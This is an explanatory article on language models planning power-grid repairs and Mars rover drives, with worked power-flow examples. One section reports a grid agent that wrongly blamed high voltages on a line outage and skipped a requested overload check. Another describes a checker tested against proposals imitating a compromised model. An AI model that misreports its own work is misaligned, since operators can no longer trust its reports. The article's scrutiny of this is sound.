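Grid operators and rover drivers both test plans on a computer model before carrying them out, because a mistake could black out a city or strand a rover that nobody can reach. Language models have written plans in both fields. In the studies below, the grid plans ran only in simulation, but a real rover followed two of the Mars plans.

### What a power-flow calculation computes

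Grid operators set the output of generators and open or close switches, but they can't choose how much power each line carries. A *power-flow calculation* works this out. It models the grid as a set of *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and solves two equations for each bus $i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
P_i &= V_i \sum_j V_j \left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right), \\
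Q_i &= V_i \sum_j V_j \left(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$, $\theta_{ij}$ is how far the alternating voltage at $i$ runs ahead of the one at $j$, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the lines. $P_i$ is *active power*, which does useful work. $Q_i$ is *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the source and equipment such as motors. It does no net work, but it takes up line capacity and affects voltage. To solve the equations, a program starts from a guess and improves it until they balance, or *converge*.

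The checker then compares the solution with the limits. Voltages must usually stay within 5% of their nominal value. A line overheats if its *apparent power*, $\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}$, exceeds its rating.

The grid must also survive the loss of any one component, which engineers call the N-1 criterion. To test this, the checker removes each line, transformer and generator in turn and repeats the calculation. A common test network with 118 buses has 186 lines and transformers, so each state needs 187 calculations, even without counting generator failures. A plan with three switching actions creates three new states, so it needs 561 calculations.

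### One dispatch plan through the tests

Suppose a town at bus 3 needs 150 megawatts (MW). It has a small gas plant and can import power from a large neighbouring grid at bus 1. One line runs directly from bus 1 to bus 3, and two more connect them through bus 2, where there are no customers. The three lines are identical, each rated at 120 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit of apparent power.

A language model proposes switching off the gas plant to save fuel. The checker starts with a linear approximation called *DC power flow*, although the grid still runs on alternating current. It sets every voltage to its nominal value and ignores resistance and reactive power. The flow on a line is then $(\theta_i - \theta_j)/x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, its opposition to changes in current. The route through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much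 power, 50 MW compared with 100 MW. Both flows are within the rating.

If the direct line fails, all 150 MW must go through bus 2, which is 30 MW too much. The checker rejects the plan and reports the excess. The model's second plan keeps the gas plant at 30 MW, which reduces imports to 120 MW. This plan passes the linear check for the failure of any one line.

The second plan fails the full calculation because the town also needs 50 units of reactive power (megavars), which the linear check ignored. After the direct line fails, the last line into the town carries $\sqrt{120^2 + 50^2} = 130$ MVA at the town's end. The town's voltage $V$ also drops. If the voltage at bus 1 is 1 and the remaining route has reactance $x$, then

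$$V^4 - (1 - 2xQ)\,V^2 + x^2(P^2 + Q^2) = 0.$$

With $x = 0.2$, $P = 1.2$ and $Q = 0.5$, in units of 100 MVA, the voltage is 0.84, far below 0.95. With all three lines in service it is 0.96, so a full calculation that covered only normal operation would not have found the problem.

A third plan raises the gas plant to 40 MW and switches on equipment in the town that supplies the 50 megavars.

| Plan | Direct line, normal operation | Route through bus 2 after the direct line fails, linear check | Same failure, full calculation |
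|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant off | 100 MW | 150 MW, fails | not needed |
| Gas plant at 30 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW, passes | voltage 0.84, fails |
| Gas plant at 40 MW, local reactive power | 73 MW | 110 MW, passes | voltage 0.97, at most 113 MVA, passes |

The third plan also survives the loss of either of the other lines, the gas plant or the reactive equipment.

The two methods differ even more under heavy load. The linear equations have a solution for any amount of power. But if the direct line is out and the town still needs 50 megavars, the remaining lines can't deliver more than about 194 MW. Above that, the equation for $V$ has no solution, and a program that looks for one never converges.

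Switching plans go through the same tests. Suppose the direct line could carry only 60 MW. Because that line takes two thirds of the imports, total imports would be limited to 90 MW. Opening the line would allow 120 MW through bus 2, which is why operators sometimes disconnect part of a grid to relieve it. But the town would then depend on a single route, so the plan would fail the single-failure test unless the town could manage without imports.

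### Repairing a grid with a solver in the loop

Language models are poor at power-flow arithmetic without a solver. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) gave three models the data for 118-bus networks and asked for the flows. The average error per line was 54 MW for GPT-5.4, 68 MW for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99 MW for GPT-5.5. When the same models could call a power-flow program, the error fell below 0.003 MW.

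The same study tested repairs on 39 scenarios, 13 for each network. Most were faults such as line outages or excessive loads. GPT-4o could change generator settings, disconnect customers or operate switches, run a power-flow calculation after each change, and try again. For comparison, it also proposed a repair without any simulation.

| Network | Fully repaired, no simulation | Fully repaired, with solver | Violations at the start | Left, no simulation | Left, with solver |
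|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 | 8 | 48 | 36 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 3 | 6 | 128 | 122 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 0 | 3 | 321 | 317 | 162 |

The solver version removed 52% of all violations, compared with 4% for the version without simulation. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the solver, because the version without it had only one attempt. The test used GPT-4o, an old model, so a current one might repair more.

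A plan can pass a check even when the agent's explanation is wrong, as one printed repair shows. The user asks the agent to disconnect line 2-3 and report any voltage violations or overloads. The power-flow program finds voltages of 1.07 at bus 5 and 1.09 at bus 7, above the limit of 1.05. The agent lowers two generator voltage settings to 1.05, runs the calculation again and finds no voltage violations. It then reports that the line outage caused the high voltages. But another example in the paper shows the same two voltages in what appears to be the same network before any line is disconnected. The printed steps also leave out the check for overloaded lines that the user asked for. For their scores, Rojas and colleagues count violations themselves after each repair instead of relying on such reports.

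### Grid-Agent and GridMind

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) reports higher repair rates. Its planner prefers to operate switches, then to place and run batteries, and lastly to cut customers' supply. The system applies each plan to a copy of the network, and a validator restores the earlier state if the plan hasn't helped. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved every violation in seven scenarios, on networks of up to 69 buses with as many as 29 simultaneous violations. The other two models, the smallest tested, succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases.

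The high scores partly reflect the available actions, which include installing a battery at whichever bus would help most. An operator facing an overload can't do that. Zhang and colleagues claim in their introduction to outperform baseline approaches, but their experiments compare only language models with one another, and they leave a comparison with conventional optimisers to future work. They also don't report whether the repaired networks could survive another failure.

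In *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), a system from Argonne National Laboratory, a language model calls one program to find the cheapest feasible dispatch and another to simulate outages one at a time. The system solved the dispatch problem on the 118-bus network with all six models tested. When asked for the five most critical lines, five models gave the same answer, with a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 mini named a partly different set and reported 165%. All six models used the same solver, so a model can still affect the result through the outages it selects and how it ranks them.

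An example in the appendix shows why a checker has to enforce its own tests. GridMind's design accepts a solution only if supply and demand match almost exactly. In the example, customers need 4,242 MW and generators supply 3,868 MW, a gap of about 374 MW, yet the system reports that the solution converged with no limit violations. The language model flagged the gap and suggested that the two totals might come from different settings. That may be right, but a checker that applied the stated tolerance to these totals would have rejected the result.

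Grid-Mind, a different system with almost the same name, assesses whether new equipment can connect to a grid. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that the system passed 49 of 56 test scenarios.

### Plans learned from the linear approximation

Utilities in California and elsewhere switch off power lines in dangerous weather to prevent wildfires. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini to suggest up to three more lines to open during these shutoffs, so that fewer customers lose power. An optimiser based on the linear approximation produced the training examples for the 118-bus network. The researchers then tested the model's plans with the full calculation.

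Plans from the untrained model failed to converge in half of the scenarios. Training reduced this to single digits, even though the optimiser did not account for voltage. In a second training stage, Chehade and Zhu ran the full calculation on several plans for each scenario and trained the model to produce plans more like those with better voltages. This improved typical voltages, though some scenarios remained difficult. A small conventional neural network trained on the same examples failed least often, so the results don't show that the task needs a language model. However, the neural network produced expensive plans more often.

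### When the checker's network model is wrong

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured how a grid checker performs when its data are inaccurate. The checker runs a linear power flow for each proposed action on a 14-bus network. It blocks the action and alerts a person if the action would overload a line, split the network or cut off too many customers. The proposals came from a random generator that imitated a compromised language model.

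In 500 simulated attacks, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions. A format check accepted all of them and the power-flow check accepted none. This second result was certain in advance, because Rafy used the same model to decide which actions were unsafe. He therefore repeated the test with errors in the checker's data:

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted, loads wrong in either direction | Unsafe actions accepted, real line ratings lower than assumed |
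|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, whereas overstated ratings all make the checker too permissive. Lowering the ratings by a safety margin would help. The exact percentages mean little for a real grid because Rafy had to invent the line ratings, which the standard 14-bus network doesn't provide. He also didn't test voltages, sequences of actions or outdated information about which switches are open.

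### Two drives on Mars

Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, because a radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to reach the planet (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Rover drivers on Earth instead plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and transmit it.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. The two main accounts come from the organisations involved: NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Together they describe this process:

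1. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude high-resolution images from orbit, data on the slope of the terrain, and knowledge from years of driving rovers.
2. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own waypoints.
3. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL developed for an earlier Mars mission.
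4. The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover, checking more than 500,000 *telemetry variables*, the measurements and status values a spacecraft reports.
5. They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

NASA JPL says the simulation was used to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. Neither gives the pass criteria or says whether any of Claude's drafts failed. The number of variables doesn't measure how accurately the simulation predicts wheel slip on loose sand.

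The only correction that the accounts describe in detail came from human review. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the engineers used pictures from the rover's own cameras to divide it more precisely. Claude hadn't seen these pictures, which showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images. Better reasoning would not have made up for the missing pictures, so the obvious improvement is to include them in Claude's input. JPL's announcement says the AI planned the route without input from human route planners, but this can only refer to the first draft.

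### What the rover did for itself

The rover also has its own navigation program, AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. According to Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, AutoNav compares about 1,700 possible paths before each manoeuvre and has controlled about 90% of the rover's driving. In 2023, it guided Perseverance through a boulder field 520 metres across. The rover drove 759 metres to cross it, avoiding rocks that were missing from the orbital images.

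AutoNav detects only the rover's surroundings and can't plan far ahead. The waypoints keep the rover away from dead ends and large hazards, while AutoNav handles obstacles that the route planner couldn't detect. A drive could therefore succeed despite poor waypoints, or fail because of an AutoNav mistake even when the waypoints were good.

### What two successful drives can show

The drives show that a language model can produce a route in the rover's command format that passes JPL's checks after small edits and works on Mars. Two drives provide very little evidence of how often this would succeed. The $3/n$ rule is too rough for two trials, but the exact formula, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the failure rate.

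The drives also can't show how much Claude's planning contributed, because the engineers' edits, the simulation and AutoNav all affected the result. A more informative test would give Claude the inputs for hundreds of past drives and run its plans in the digital twin. Rover drivers could then compare them with the human plans without knowing which was which. Neither account reports such a test. The engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, but this is an estimate reported by Claude's developer.

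Clubic's August 2026 overview of the rover's autonomy mentions no drives planned by Claude after December. Two articles from late October 2026 concern a different program, the On Board Planner, which has scheduled the rover's activities since 5 October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that the rover's activities used to start at fixed times set on Earth. The On Board Planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities really take, which has significantly reduced idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. These gains come from a scheduling program and are not evidence about language models.

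### How the two settings differ

| | Power grid | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Time for checks | hours for the next day's schedule, sometimes only minutes after a fault | the team can finish all checks before it sends the plan |
| Main weakness of the simulation | wrong loads, line ratings or switch positions | unknown soil and obstacles |
| Undoing a mistake | operators can often reverse a switching action, but not a blackout or damaged equipment | the rover can stop or turn back unless it is stuck |
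| Human role | simulated repairs ran without approval, though a real control room would normally require it | engineers review each plan but can't intervene in time during a drive |

The physics of power flow is well understood, so a grid simulator with accurate data can be very reliable. A rover simulator has to predict how wheels will behave on ground that nobody has tested. In 2009, the rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. Mars mission teams compensate by planning slowly and cautiously, because a rover can wait another day for a better plan.

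After a power line fails, a grid operator may have only minutes before another overheats. Language models are fast enough for some of this work. In the Grid-Agent tests, the fastest model resolved violations in less than six seconds on average. But the test networks had at most 69 buses, and Zhang and colleagues expect networks with thousands of buses to need several cooperating planners.

### What authorities ask for

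In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as power stations and water pumps. The agencies advise operators to test AI systems before connecting them to such equipment, keep people responsible for decisions, and provide a safe way to continue if the AI fails. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. Having a separate power-flow program accept or reject the plan a model proposes fits this advice better than having the model judge its own plan.

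The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document the system, make it accurate and robust, have it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A language model that only suggests cheaper generator schedules may not count as high-risk, but an AI system that decides whether a switching action is safe probably would.
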